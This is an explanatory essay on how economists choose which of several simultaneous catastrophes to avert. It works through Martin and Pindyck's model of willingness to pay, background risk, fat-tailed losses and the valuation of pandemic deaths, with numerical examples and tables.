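# Choosing which catastrophes to avert when several threaten at once

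## The problem and the ideas it needs

Governments spend money to prevent disasters that may never come. They stockpile vaccines against a pandemic, negotiate arms control to make nuclear war less likely, and cut greenhouse-gas emissions to avoid the worst outcomes of climate change. Economists usually judge such spending by cost-benefit analysis, in which they put a value on a policy's benefits and approve it if that value exceeds its cost. They mostly do this for one threat at a time, but a society faces many threats at once and has to decide which of them to pay to avert.

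A catastrophe, in this field, is an event that cuts a society's total consumption, its population or both by a noticeable share. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society can do worse by averting every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs than by averting only some of them. Faced with five such catastrophes, it might do best to avert three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios of benefit to cost. The result comes from the size of the projects. Preventing a global catastrophe changes how rich a society is, and so changes the value of everything else it might buy, including the prevention of other catastrophes. (Threats to humanity's survival, which would leave nobody to be poorer, reverse the pattern.)

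### What an extra unit of consumption is worth

Consumption means the goods and services people use, though economists who study catastrophes define it broadly. They assume that each extra unit of consumption adds less to welfare than the one before, so a thousand dollars matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. This is called diminishing marginal utility. Utility is the welfare that a level of consumption brings, and marginal utility is the welfare from one more unit.

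How fast marginal utility falls is a matter of judgement, and a single number, relative risk aversion (η), expresses it. The usual formula for the utility of consumption C is

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η),

which makes marginal utility equal to C^(−η). When η is 1 the formula gives way to the logarithm of C, and halving consumption doubles the value of an extra unit. When η is 2, halving consumption quadruples that value; when η is 4, it multiplies it by sixteen. The name comes from gambling. A person who feels a loss more than an equal gain will refuse a fair bet, and the higher η is, the more that person will pay to avoid one. "Relative" means that the stakes are percentages of consumption, so that under this formula rich and poor react alike to a bet on a tenth of what they have. For η above 1 utility comes out negative, which is harmless. Only comparisons matter, and a number closer to zero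 is better.

Economists disagree about the right value of η. Martin and Pindyck mostly assume a value above 1 in their calculations, and they cite work in finance and macroeconomics that puts it between 2 and 5 or higher. *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) gives 1 to 4 as the more common range in public economics. It traces part of the difficulty to using the same number to express attitudes to risk, to inequality between people and to inequality between dates. The formula is still standard. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), for example, uses it to measure the welfare of the whole world in a model of climate risk and asset prices.

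### Willingness to pay and the cost of prevention

Willingness to pay (w) is the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert a catastrophe. It measures the benefit of prevention, not the cost. If society would give up at most 10% of its consumption to avert a threat, and averting it costs 15%, society may be wise to leave the threat alone.

Some real programmes cost a lump sum, while others have annual expenses that change over time. To compare these costs with w, Martin and Pindyck convert each into a prevention cost (τ), the share of consumption that a permanent tax would have to take to pay for averting the catastrophe. A society facing only one catastrophe should simply avert it if w exceeds τ.

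### Small projects and large ones

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis values a project's gains and losses at the marginal utility people have without the project. This is sensible for a dam that protects one valley from floods, because the dam barely changes national consumption. The analyst is in effect approximating the curved utility function with a straight line, which matches the curve closely over a small change in consumption.

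A non-marginal project is large enough to change total consumption, and so the value of an extra unit of consumption. Dietz and Hepburn call a project non-marginal when the straight-line method, which values every unit of a gain at the current marginal utility, stops being a good approximation. With logarithmic utility, a one-off gain of 10% of consumption adds 0.095 to utility, while the straight-line method gives 0.100, an overstatement of about 5%. An error of that size can matter because few projects have benefits far above their costs, and errors of a percentage point or two a year can add up over decades.

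With two large projects there is a further difficulty, because the worth of each depends on the other. Let e₁ and e₂ be the resources society spends on them and W the resulting welfare. Martin and Pindyck approximate W as

W(e₁, e₂) ≈ W(0, 0) + e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + ½(e₁²W₁₁ + e₂²W₂₂) + e₁e₂W₁₂,

where the subscripts on W stand for its first and second derivatives when society spends nothing. The terms e₁W₁ and e₂W₂ are what ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures, and an analyst can work out each without knowing the other. The last term ties the projects together. If each takes a thousandth of consumption, e₁e₂ is a millionth and nobody need care. If each takes 30%, the product is 9%. A long list of small projects can cause the same trouble, since what matters is their combined effect on consumption.

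### An example with two catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck illustrate the problem with a simple example. Two catastrophes, A and B, will each halve consumption at a known later date unless society averts them. Consumption is 1 today. At the later date it will be 1 if society averts both catastrophes, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Relative risk aversion is 2, so the utility of consumption C is −1/C. Welfare is the undiscounted sum of utility today and at the later date. A society that does nothing has welfare of −1 − 4 = −5.

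If society gives up a share w at both dates to avert A while B is still coming, it has 1 − w today and half of that later, so its welfare is −3/(1 − w). This equals −5, the welfare from doing nothing, when w is 40%, so 40% is the most it would give up. To avert both catastrophes, it would give up at most 60%, the share at which −2/(1 − w) equals −5. If B had never existed, doing nothing about A would give welfare of −3 and averting it would give −2/(1 − w), so society would give up at most 33%.

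So B makes preventing A more valuable, raising w from 33% to 40%. B is a background risk that makes the future poorer, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society. (This needs η above 1. With logarithmic utility, w is about 29% whether or not B exists.) Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, but 60% to avert both, rather than the sum, 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more once it has given up a large part of its consumption.

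Suppose next that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each prevention is worth 40%, so each looks like a good buy. The tax for B falls on the 65% of consumption that the tax for A has left, which gives these results:

| Society averts | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

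Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. Averting A lowers today's utility by 0.54 and raises later utility by 0.92. Averting B as well lowers today's utility by a further 0.83 and raises later utility by only 0.71. The tax for B takes less consumption today than the tax for A (0.23 against 0.35), but it lowers utility more because the tax for A has already made society poorer. Averting B also adds more to later consumption than averting A did, but it raises utility less because averting A has already left people less poor at that date.

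The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 35%. In this example, society should avert both catastrophes if each costs less than a third of consumption to avert, only one if the cost is between a third and 40%, and neither if it is higher. Between about 37% and 40%, averting either catastrophe alone is still worth the cost, but averting both leaves society worse off than averting neither. The example also lets the taxes compound, which makes the combined cost lower than if they were added together. If two taxes of 35% added up to 70%, averting both would reduce welfare to −6.67.

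The change in how much people have to consume fully explains the result in the example. Relative risk aversion stays at 2 throughout, and there is no uncertainty, since both catastrophes are sure to happen unless society acts. *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), the American Economic Association's popular account of the paper, gives a different explanation, that society becomes more willing to take risks once it has removed a big one and so will pay less for protection against the rest. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the example does not need it.

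### Two meanings of "in isolation"

Economists often warn against assessing catastrophes "in isolation", a phrase that Martin and Pindyck use for two different calculations. In their example, the benefit of averting one catastrophe "considered in isolation" is the 40% that society would pay to avert it while the other is still coming. When they introduce their general model, they use "in isolation" to mean that society faces no other type of catastrophe, which would give 33% in the example.

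Under the one-at-a-time test, a society averts a catastrophe if w exceeds τ, with w measured while every other catastrophe remains in place. The no-background test makes the same comparison, but measures w as if no other catastrophe existed. At a cost of 35%, A and B both pass the one-at-a-time test, where w is 40%, and both fail the no-background test, where w is 33%. A society that followed the one-at-a-time test would avert both and end with welfare of −4.73, while one that followed the no-background test would avert neither and stay at −5, and neither choice is the best available.

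Each figure is still correct in some situation. While B is still coming, averting A is worth 40% of consumption. Once society has averted A, B is the only threat left, and averting it is worth 33% of the remaining consumption. Martin and Pindyck get the same figure by starting with the value of averting both. Averting the pair is worth 60% and averting A alone is worth 40%. The difference is 20 points, which is a third of the 60% that society would have left after paying its maximum for A. The one-at-a-time test goes wrong because it values averting each catastrophe as if society would avert no other.

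The two mistakes have opposite effects when η is above 1. A study of climate policy that includes no other threat will undervalue prevention if pandemics and wars remain possible. Several agencies will together do too much prevention if each allows for all the other threats but not for the other agencies' plans to remove them.

### Earlier work on large projects

The problem with evaluating large projects was known before 2015. In their 1972 guidelines on project evaluation for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, Dasgupta, Sen and Marglin acknowledged that their method assumed a project was small relative to total consumption. For larger projects, they wrote in a passage that Dietz and Hepburn quote, "One would like to know what rule should replace it." They offered only a rough calculation for a one-off benefit, using a utility function of the same form as the one in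 the example above.

Little and Mirrlees made a similar point in their 1974 book on project appraisal. Their retrospective on the book, *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (1990), lists an allowance for the price changes that a large project causes. They also recommend a correction for uncertainty, with relative risk aversion set at 2. It lowers a project's value if the project's profits rise and fall with national income, and raises it if they move in the opposite direction. The reasoning resembles that behind background risk, since in both cases a benefit counts for more when it arrives in hard times. But their correction takes national income as given, and a project to avert a catastrophe changes it.

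An American executive order of 1981 required federal agencies to show that the benefits of major new rules outweighed the costs, and analysts generally valued each rule, or each part of one, separately. *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*, a 1989 article by the economists Hoehn and Randall, argues that the sum of these separate values must exaggerate the total benefit once there are enough proposals. If every new proposal, valued by itself, is worth at least 1% of the economy's resources, then 101 proposals are together valued at more than the whole economy, which is more than anyone could pay. An earlier version of the argument appears in their *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (1985). Hoehn and Randall proposed valuing the whole package at once, or valuing its parts in sequence, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place.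 The value of a part then depends on its position in the sequence, just as averting B is worth 40% before A is averted and 33% afterwards.

The idea of background risk has a separate history in the theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) found the conditions on the utility function which guarantee that a person who already carries one risk, with no gain on average, will become more cautious about other, unrelated risks. This result is related to Martin and Pindyck's but different, because Gollier and Pratt's background risk may leave average wealth unchanged, whereas the catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck study always make society poorer.

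Dietz and Hepburn then measured how much the error matters in practice. They took a plan to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million and valued it with DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. With η at 0.5 and later welfare discounted at 1% a year, the conventional method missed the plan's true value by 25 trillion dollars, or about 30%. With η at 1, the plan was slightly beneficial, but the conventional method made it look harmful on two of the three growth paths they tried. They caution against putting much weight on net benefits so close to zero. They also found errors for a hydroelectric dam in Laos whose construction cost about a tenth of the country's annual consumption. The conventional method got the sign of the dam's net benefit wrong for some values of η between 3 and 3.75.

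Dietz and Hepburn, however, valued one large project at a time and did not address how to choose among several. Martin and Pindyck gave a rule for choosing, from a set of large projects with known costs and benefits, the combination that leaves society best off. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. The two-period example needs no such rule, because its catastrophes are identical and there are only three outcomes to compare. Real threats differ in likelihood, severity and cost, they arrive at unknown dates, and many can strike more than once, so even finding w for one of them takes some work.

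## Valuing the prevention of one catastrophe while others remain

Martin and Pindyck value the prevention of a real threat by extending their two-date example to an endless future in which society can lose consumption at any moment, more than once and from several causes. Each threat imposes a yearly burden on welfare, and the benefit of averting it is that burden divided by a discount rate that is the same for all the threats.

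### Growth with random setbacks

Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g, but catastrophes of several types interrupt the growth at random. Each type has an arrival rate (λ), which is the expected number of events per year. A type with λ of 0.02 strikes once every 50 years on average, and the chance of an event next year doesn't depend on when the last one happened. Each event permanently removes a share of consumption, and growth then resumes at the old rate from the lower level. The share varies between events, and the types are independent of one another.

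Pandemics and terrorist attacks can recur, but a climate catastrophe might happen only once. Martin and Pindyck work out the once-only case in an appendix. In their main model, they let every type of catastrophe recur because w then stays constant over time. A society that has just lost a sixth of its consumption still faces the same growth rate, arrival rates and percentage losses, so it would give up the same share of its remaining consumption to avert the next event.

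Let z be the share of consumption that survives an event. For η above 1 utility is a negative number, and an event multiplies it by z^(1−η), which is greater than 1. If η is 2 and an event leaves 80% of consumption, utility moves 25% further below zero. The utility-loss rate (L) of a catastrophe type is its arrival rate times the average of these proportional losses:

L = λ × (E[z^(1−η)] − 1),

where E stands for the average over all the sizes an event might have.

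Growth works in the other direction. It brings utility closer to zero at a rate of (η−1)g a year, because later generations are richer. Society also discounts later welfare merely for being later, at the time preference rate (δ). Putting these together, the expected utility of date t, discounted to today, is e^(−At)/(1−η), where

A = δ + (η−1)g − ΣL.

The sum ΣL covers every threat society faces, including the one it is thinking of averting and any that nobody can avert. Adding up over all future dates gives total welfare of

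W = −1 / ((η−1)A).

A is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. When A is large, only the next few decades matter much. When it is close to zero, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and welfare is very low. The formula makes sense only if A is above zero.

### The benefit of averting one threat

If society averts catastrophe i, the term L_i drops out of the sum and A rises to A + L_i. If society also gives up a share w_i of its consumption forever, utility at every date is multiplied by (1−w_i)^(1−η). Willingness to pay is the share at which this bargain leaves welfare exactly where it was:

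(1−w_i)^(1−η) / (A + L_i) = 1 / A.

Multiplying both sides by A + L_i and subtracting 1 gives

(1−w_i)^(1−η) − 1 = L_i / A.

The left-hand side is the benefit in utility terms (B), the proportional loss of utility that society would accept in exchange for averting the catastrophe. So

B_i = L_i / A and w_i = 1 − (1 + B_i)^(−1/(η−1)).

Martin and Pindyck use a more general notation that allows for other patterns of growth and loss, but their result reduces to these two formulas for this model. B has the same form as the price of a bond that pays L dollars a year forever, which is L/A dollars when the interest rate is A.

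Background risk affects B only through A. If an unrelated threat appears alongside a pandemic threat, pandemics strike as often as before and take the same shares of consumption, so their L does not change. But the new threat adds its own L to the sum, which lowers A, and dividing the pandemics' unchanged L by a smaller A gives a larger B. As in the two-period example, a poorer future makes prevention more valuable.

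However, a pandemic destroys a percentage of consumption, so a poorer society has less to lose, which reduces the value of prevention. When η is above 1, the higher value of each remaining unit of consumption outweighs this effect, and background risk raises w. When η is below 1, background risk lowers w. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the two effects cancel.

### A mega-virus, alone and in company

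To put numbers into the formula, an analyst has to say how large the losses might be. Martin and Pindyck assume that z follows a power distribution, with density βz^(β−1) between 0 and 1. A higher β means smaller losses. On average an event leaves a share β/(β+1) of consumption, and the chance that it leaves less than a share x is x^β. When β is 5, the average loss is a sixth of consumption, and about 3% of events destroy more than half. When β is 100, the average loss is about 1%, and losses above a tenth almost never happen. Modellers have often used this kind of distribution for floods and hurricanes, and Barro and Jin found in 2011 that it fits historical data on large falls in consumption well.

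With this distribution the utility-loss rate becomes

L = λ(η−1) / (β−η+1).

Martin and Pindyck call a pandemic on the scale of the 1918–19 influenza a "mega-virus". They set λ, g and δ to 0.02 and β to 5. With η at 2, L is 0.02 × 1/4, or 0.005. If the virus were the only threat, A would be 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.035, and B would be 0.005/0.035, or one seventh. Society would then give up 12.5% of its consumption to eliminate the threat.

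*Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) lists six other threats, from nuclear terrorism to earthquakes, whose utility-loss rates total about 0.0086. Including them lowers A to 0.0264 and raises B to 0.189, and w becomes 15.9%. The paper prints the two values of w side by side, and the gap between them widens sharply as η rises. The table applies the same formulas to other values of η.

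| η | L of the virus | A, virus only | w, virus only | A, all seven threats | w, all seven threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0350 | 12.5% | 0.0264 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0467 | 11.8% | 0.0277 | 17.8% |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0500 | 14.5% | 0.0148 | 30.9% |
| 4.3 | 0.0388 | 0.0472 | 16.6% | 0.0025 | 57.3% |

Without background risk, a higher η makes little difference to w. It gives more weight to severe losses but less to the future, because future people will be richer and need help less. With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, society would give up about 18% to avert the virus, more than it would at 2, 3 or 4. Once the other six threats are present, w rises quickly with η, mostly because A shrinks. An analyst who omits the background risk therefore makes a modest error when η is 2 and a very large one when it is 4.

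The omission is hard to avoid entirely, since A depends on every serious threat. Martin and Pindyck leave out nuclear war, asteroids and accidents with new technologies, among others. When η is above 1, each omission makes A too high and every w on the list too low.

### Why benefits add and willingness to pay does not

Suppose society averts a whole set S of catastrophes. All their utility-loss rates drop out of the sum, so A rises by their total. The same steps as before then give

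B_S = (sum of L_i over S) / A = sum of B_i over S.

The benefits add because every B_i has the same denominator, the A of a society that has averted nothing. With η = 2 and the other five threats still present, averting both the virus and nuclear terrorism gives B = 0.189 + 0.095 = 0.284.

Willingness to pay, w, is not additive because each further unit of benefit, B, raises it by less than the one before. Under the formula w = 1 − (1 + B)^(−1/(η−1)), w rises from zero towards 100% as B grows. Averting the virus is worth 15.9% of consumption and averting nuclear terrorism 8.6%, but averting both is worth 22.1% rather than their sum, 24.5%.

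Taking the second payment out of what is left after the first, instead of adding the two, still gives too large a total, 1 − (1−0.159)(1−0.086), or 23.2%. This is true whenever η is above 1, because the product (1 + B₁)(1 + B₂) exceeds 1 + B₁ + B₂ by B₁B₂. Paying w₁ and then w₂ therefore reduces utility by more than averting both catastrophes would raise it.

Additivity depends on assuming that risks stay constant over an endless future, which makes welfare the reciprocal of a sum of rates. It fails in the two-period example because the two losses occur on the same date and compound. Averting one catastrophe there has a B of 0.67, while averting both has a B of 1.5. An analyst who expects a threat to grow or vanish over the coming decades can't assume that the benefits add exactly.

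### The limit set by very large losses

The formula for L has β−η+1 in the denominator, so it works only if β is greater than η−1. This condition ensures that the probability of extreme losses falls faster than their damage grows. If η is 4, an event that leaves a tenth of consumption multiplies utility by a thousand, and one that leaves a hundredth multiplies it by a million. If β is 5, the chance of being left with less than a tenth is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of being left with less than a hundredth is 1 in 10 billion, so the average damage is finite. If β is 2, those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold drop in remaining consumption then adds more to the average than the last, and L is infinite.

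A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that for their method to work, "catastrophes cannot be too fat-tailed."

The method fails before η reaches the limit of β+1. As η approaches that limit, L grows without bound while the other terms in A rise only steadily, so A reaches zero first. For the virus alone, with β at 5, the limit is 6, but A reaches zero when η is about 5.2. The climate catastrophe on the paper's list has a β of 4, which lowers the limit to 5, and with all seven threats A reaches zero when η is about 4.3. That is within the range of 2 to 5 or higher cited in the paper for η. The paper's chart of optimal policies includes a region where expected utility is undefined.

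Near that point every valuation becomes unreliable, even for mild threats, because they all share the same A. Floods on the paper's list remove about 1% of consumption on average. With η at 4.3 and no other threats, society would give up about 2% of its consumption to avert them. With the other six threats present, it would give up 31%. The figure rises because A has almost reached zero, not because the floods are any worse. At zero, the formula implies that society would give up everything to avert any threat on the list.

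Even well inside the limit, the answer can depend on events that nobody has observed. For the climate catastrophe with η at 4, one event in sixteen destroys more than half of consumption, and these events account for about 65% of L. One event in 10,000 destroys more than nine tenths. At the assumed arrival rate, society should expect such an event once in 2.5 million years, which is too rare for any historical record to confirm that part of the distribution, yet these events account for about 13% of L.

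Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails. People rarely know the parameters of a rare risk and have to estimate them from limited experience. The uncertainty that remains after they have learned all they can from the evidence fattens the tail of the distribution they should use for prediction. In the version published in 2009, he concluded that the effect of fat tails on climate policy can readily outweigh that of discounting.

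Weitzman's best-known result is the dismal theorem. As Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion, society has an indefinitely large expected loss from unlikely events with severe consequences. Standard cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer. Taken literally, the theorem would justify any sacrifice for the slightest reduction in risk, which no society would accept. It is better read as a warning that the calculation then depends entirely on the assumed shape of the probability distribution's tail and on how utility behaves as consumption approaches zero.

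Whether a particular risk has such a tail is partly an empirical question. An infinite average can't be observed directly, because the average of any finite set of numbers is finite. But the tail index, which measures how quickly large values become rarer, can be estimated. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) estimated it for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They used results from three common models of the climate and the economy, and previously published estimates. They found that the results from two of the models did not support the theorem, while those from the third did at low discount rates with most methods of estimation. The published estimates gave it qualified support.

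This evidence is less direct than it looks, because a tail in model results reflects the modellers' assumptions about damage and discounting as well as the climate itself. It still suggests that analysts cannot assume fat tails for every risk or rule them out for climate change. To check whether the assumed tail determines the result, analysts can change η or β slightly and see whether w jumps.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

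A pandemic does most of its harm by killing people, and its effect on the survivors' consumption may be small. The 1918–19 influenza killed 4 to 5% of the populations of Europe and the United States but had little effect on economic output per survivor. To compare such an event with a recession, an analyst needs to know what fall in consumption would be as bad as a death.

Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers infer such values from choices like taking a dangerous job for higher pay. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that most estimates lie between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with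 an average of about 7. Seven times lifetime consumption was about $11 million for an American in 2017, somewhat more than the nearly $10 million that the Environmental Protection Agency used.

The usual utility formula gives no sensible value for death when η is above 1. If the consumption of the dead fell to zero, each death would be infinitely bad. If their utility fell to zero, death would count as an improvement, because the utility of the living is negative. Martin and Pindyck instead choose the utility of death that matches people's observed choices. Let s be the value of a statistical life as a multiple of lifetime consumption C, and let v(C) be the utility that society assigns to a person who has died, which may include the benefit to heirs. When the risk of death is small, people will trade money for safety at the rate (u(C) − v(C))/u′(C), where u′ is marginal utility. Setting this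 equal to sC gives

v(C) = u(C) − sC × u′(C) = u(εC), with ε = [1 + s(η−1)]^(−1/(η−1)).

A death is therefore as bad as one person's consumption falling to a fraction ε of its former level. With s at 7 and η at 2, ε is one eighth, so a death counts the same as that person losing 87.5% of their consumption.

For a pandemic that kills a share d of the population, the fall in everyone's consumption that would do equal harm is

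1 − [1 + s(η−1)d]^(−1/(η−1)).

With s at 7 and η at 2, the deaths of 5% of the population are as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, and the deaths of 10% as bad as a 41% fall. The mega-virus's β also comes from converting deaths into lost consumption. In the 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck expected the next pandemic to kill 3.5% of people, set s to 6, and multiplied the death rate by five to get a 17.5% fall in consumption. The formula above gives 17.4%. A 17.5% loss implies a β of 4.7, which they rounded to 5.

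The multiple of five does not hold for much larger death rates. With η at 4, the deaths of 80% of the population count as a 62% fall in consumption, so the multiple is below one. (The loss of the whole population needs separate treatment, since no survivors remain to bear an equivalent loss.)

### Pandemics and recessions together

In the later paper, Martin and Pindyck value deaths directly instead of treating a pandemic as a fall in everyone's consumption. They assume that population grows by 1% a year and consumption per person by 2%. In their model, pandemics reduce the population without changing the survivors' consumption, while economic disasters reduce consumption without killing anyone. They set δ at 5%, η at 3 and s at 7.

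This treatment removes the fat-tail limit for pandemics. The harm from each death is finite, and deaths can't exceed the population, so the expected harm is finite whatever the value of β for deaths. In the 2015 version, a high enough η made the mega-virus infinitely bad only because that version represented deaths as a fall in consumption. The limit still applies to economic disasters.

They use two pandemic scenarios. In the low-risk one, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. In the high-risk one, it arrives every 25 years and is no more deadly. They take the economic disasters from Barro and Ursúa's 2008 study of contractions since 1870. The low-risk scenario uses worldwide data, which imply an average contraction of 12% every 13 years. The high-risk scenario uses American data, which imply smaller but much more frequent contractions that add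 up to a greater loss over time.

| | Low-risk scenario | High-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| w to avert pandemics | about 10% | 18% |
| Part of it due to economic risk | about 40% | 35% |
| w to avert economic disasters | about 23% | 31% |
| Part of it due to pandemic risk | about 13% | 17% |

The risk of recessions makes preventing pandemics more valuable, and vice versa. The effect on the value of preventing pandemics is larger because economic risk is the larger of the two risks. With the low-risk figures, the paper's formula gives a w for pandemics of 9.5% when economic risk is included and 6.3% when it is not. Economic risk therefore accounts for about a third of the 9.5%, close to the share that Martin and Pindyck give when they discuss the policy implications.

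The estimates of background risk are probably too high. The model treats every contraction as permanent, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found in 2013 that countries recover about half of the lost output on average. The historical record is also limited, since many of its worst contractions come from three events, the two world wars and the Great Depression. But even with no economic risk, averting pandemics would be worth at least 5 to 10% of consumption, depending on η, or around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

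The two papers do not fit together perfectly, because benefits no longer add exactly once deaths are included directly. The population then contains two groups with different levels of utility, the living and the dead. The discrepancy is small in the low-risk scenario, where the separate values of B are 0.22 for pandemics and 0.72 for economic disasters. These add up to 0.94, compared with 0.96 for averting both. Martin and Pindyck therefore compare welfare under each possible policy when they include deaths.

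### Objections to valuing lives this way

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it may be a poor guide to large ones. Martin and Pindyck reply that even a severe pandemic is a small risk to each person. In their low-risk scenario the chance of dying in one is below 1 in 1,000 a year, so the reply is a good one for pandemics like that of 1918. It would be much weaker for an event likely to kill most people. The error could then go in either direction, because people may be willing to pay far more to escape certain death but can't pay more than they have. Hugonnier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an average person would pay only about $447,000 to escape it, against a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million.

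Adding up the values of individual lives creates a more serious difficulty. At s of 7, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck concede that this sum overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. They therefore lower s to 2 or 3, which still gives a w of 4 to 9% for pandemics. This range supports their conclusion that governments spend too little on preventing pandemics. It is less useful for choosing between threats, because w might be off by half, and an error that large can change which projects society should pick.

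The model also makes the value of a life rise in proportion to consumption. Studies across different incomes find that it rises only about half as fast, and Kaplow showed in 2005 that this finding is inconsistent with η above 1. Martin and Pindyck answer that they assume everyone has the same consumption before a catastrophe, so they never compare a rich person's life with a poor person's. Their answer doesn't cover comparisons over time, because consumption in their model grows at 2% a year. If the value of a life grows more slowly than that, they overvalue lives lost in the distant future.

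Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether a larger population is better, and Martin and Pindyck do not try to settle the question. They count deaths in a catastrophe as purely bad because societies go to great lengths to save lives. In their 2019 draft, the model also implied that natural population growth lowers welfare. They withdrew that implication in the revised paper because adding a constant to everyone's utility can reverse it without changing any w.

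Finally, COVID-19 reduced the incomes of people who survived it, a loss the model excludes. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this and say the model could be extended to include such losses. Including them would raise the value of preventing pandemics, so on this point their estimates are too low.

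## Choosing the set to avert

Once analysts have a w and a τ for every threat, society has to find the combination of preventions that leaves it best off. Martin and Pindyck's rule scores every possible combination, and society should choose the one with the highest score.

### A score for every set

Costs first have to be in the same units as the benefit B, which is a proportional loss of utility. The cost in utility terms (K) is the loss that the prevention tax actually causes:

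K = (1−τ)^(1−η) − 1.

If η is 2, a 20% tax makes K equal to 0.25. For any one catastrophe, B exceeds K whenever w exceeds τ.

Suppose that society averts every catastrophe in a set S. The taxes compound, so they multiply consumption at every date by the product of the terms (1−τ_i), and they multiply utility by the product of the terms (1+K_i). Averting the catastrophes also raises the discount rate A to A + ΣL_i. Since each L_i is A times B_i, this equals A(1 + ΣB_i). Welfare was −1/((η−1)A) when society did nothing, a value that can be written W₀. It now becomes

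W_S = W₀ × (product of (1+K_i) over S) / (1 + sum of B_i over S) = W₀ / V(S),

where the score V is

V(S) = (1 + sum of B_i over S) / (product of (1+K_i) over S).

W₀ is negative, so dividing it by a larger number improves it by bringing it closer to zero. The best set is therefore the one with the highest V. Doing nothing has a V of 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply".

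Averting S and paying for it is as good as averting nothing and having consumption permanently multiplied by V^(1/(η−1)), where V is the score of S. When η is 2, this factor equals V, so averting a set with a score of 1.41 is as good as a permanent 41% rise in consumption.

### The hurdle for one more project

Suppose society has settled on a set S and is considering whether to avert catastrophe j as well. Doing so adds B_j to the top of the score and multiplies the bottom by 1+K_j. The score rises if

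(1 + ΣB_i + B_j) / (1 + ΣB_i) > 1 + K_j,

which simplifies to

B_j / K_j > 1 + ΣB_i,

where the sum covers the catastrophes in S. The right-hand side is the hurdle that project j has to exceed. If S is empty the hurdle is 1, and the condition is the same as the one-at-a-time test. Every prevention that society adds then raises the hurdle for the rest by the amount of its own B.

Martin and Pindyck give an example with a severe threat and a mild one, with η at 3.

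| | w | τ | B | K | B/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe threat | 60% | 20% | 5.25 | 0.56 | 9.3 |
| Mild threat | 20% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.23 | 2.4 |

Both threats easily pass the one-at-a-time test, but society should avert only the severe one. Averting it sets a hurdle of 6.25 for the mild threat, whose ratio is only 2.4. Averting the severe threat alone scores 4.00, compared with 3.53 for averting both and 1.27 for averting the mild one alone.

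Working in shares of consumption gives the same answer. Society would give up 60% of consumption to avert the severe threat and 61.7% to avert both. The extra 1.7 percentage points are about 4% of the 40% that would remain after averting the severe threat, less than the 10% that the tax for the mild threat takes.

Averting both threats would be worthwhile only if w for the mild threat were above 36%, more than three times the cost of prevention. If it rose above 67%, society should avert only that threat, because also averting the one with a w of 60% would no longer be worth the cost. With η at 2, the range in which society should avert both is much wider, from 22% to 83%. These comparisons keep the other values of w and τ fixed as η changes.

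A project can also enter or leave the best set when nothing about it has changed. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting catastrophes X, Y and Z costs 20%, 10% and 5% of consumption, and η is 2. Society would pay 50% to avert Y and 20% to avert Z. The best set then depends on what it would pay to avert X:

| w for X | Best set |
|---|---|
| Below 36% | Y and Z |
| 36% to 73% | X, Y and Z |
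| 73% to 89% | X and Y |
| Above 89% | X only |

The paper gives rounder thresholds of 30%, 70% and 90%. In every row, averting Z costs 5% and is worth 20% by itself, but society should not avert it once averting X is valuable enough. An agency responsible for Z could not discover this from its own figures, even if they were accurate.

### Why the hurdle rises

The hurdle includes the benefits of the projects already chosen, but not their costs. This may seem odd, since the taxes that fund those projects have made society poorer.

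The benefits matter because averting the catastrophes in S removes background risk, which raises A to A(1 + ΣB_i). The benefit of averting j therefore falls from B_j = L_j/A to B_j/(1 + ΣB_i). Project j clears the hurdle if this smaller benefit exceeds K_j. In the example with the severe and mild threats, averting the severe one reduces the benefit of averting the mild one from 0.56 to 0.09, which is below its cost of 0.23.

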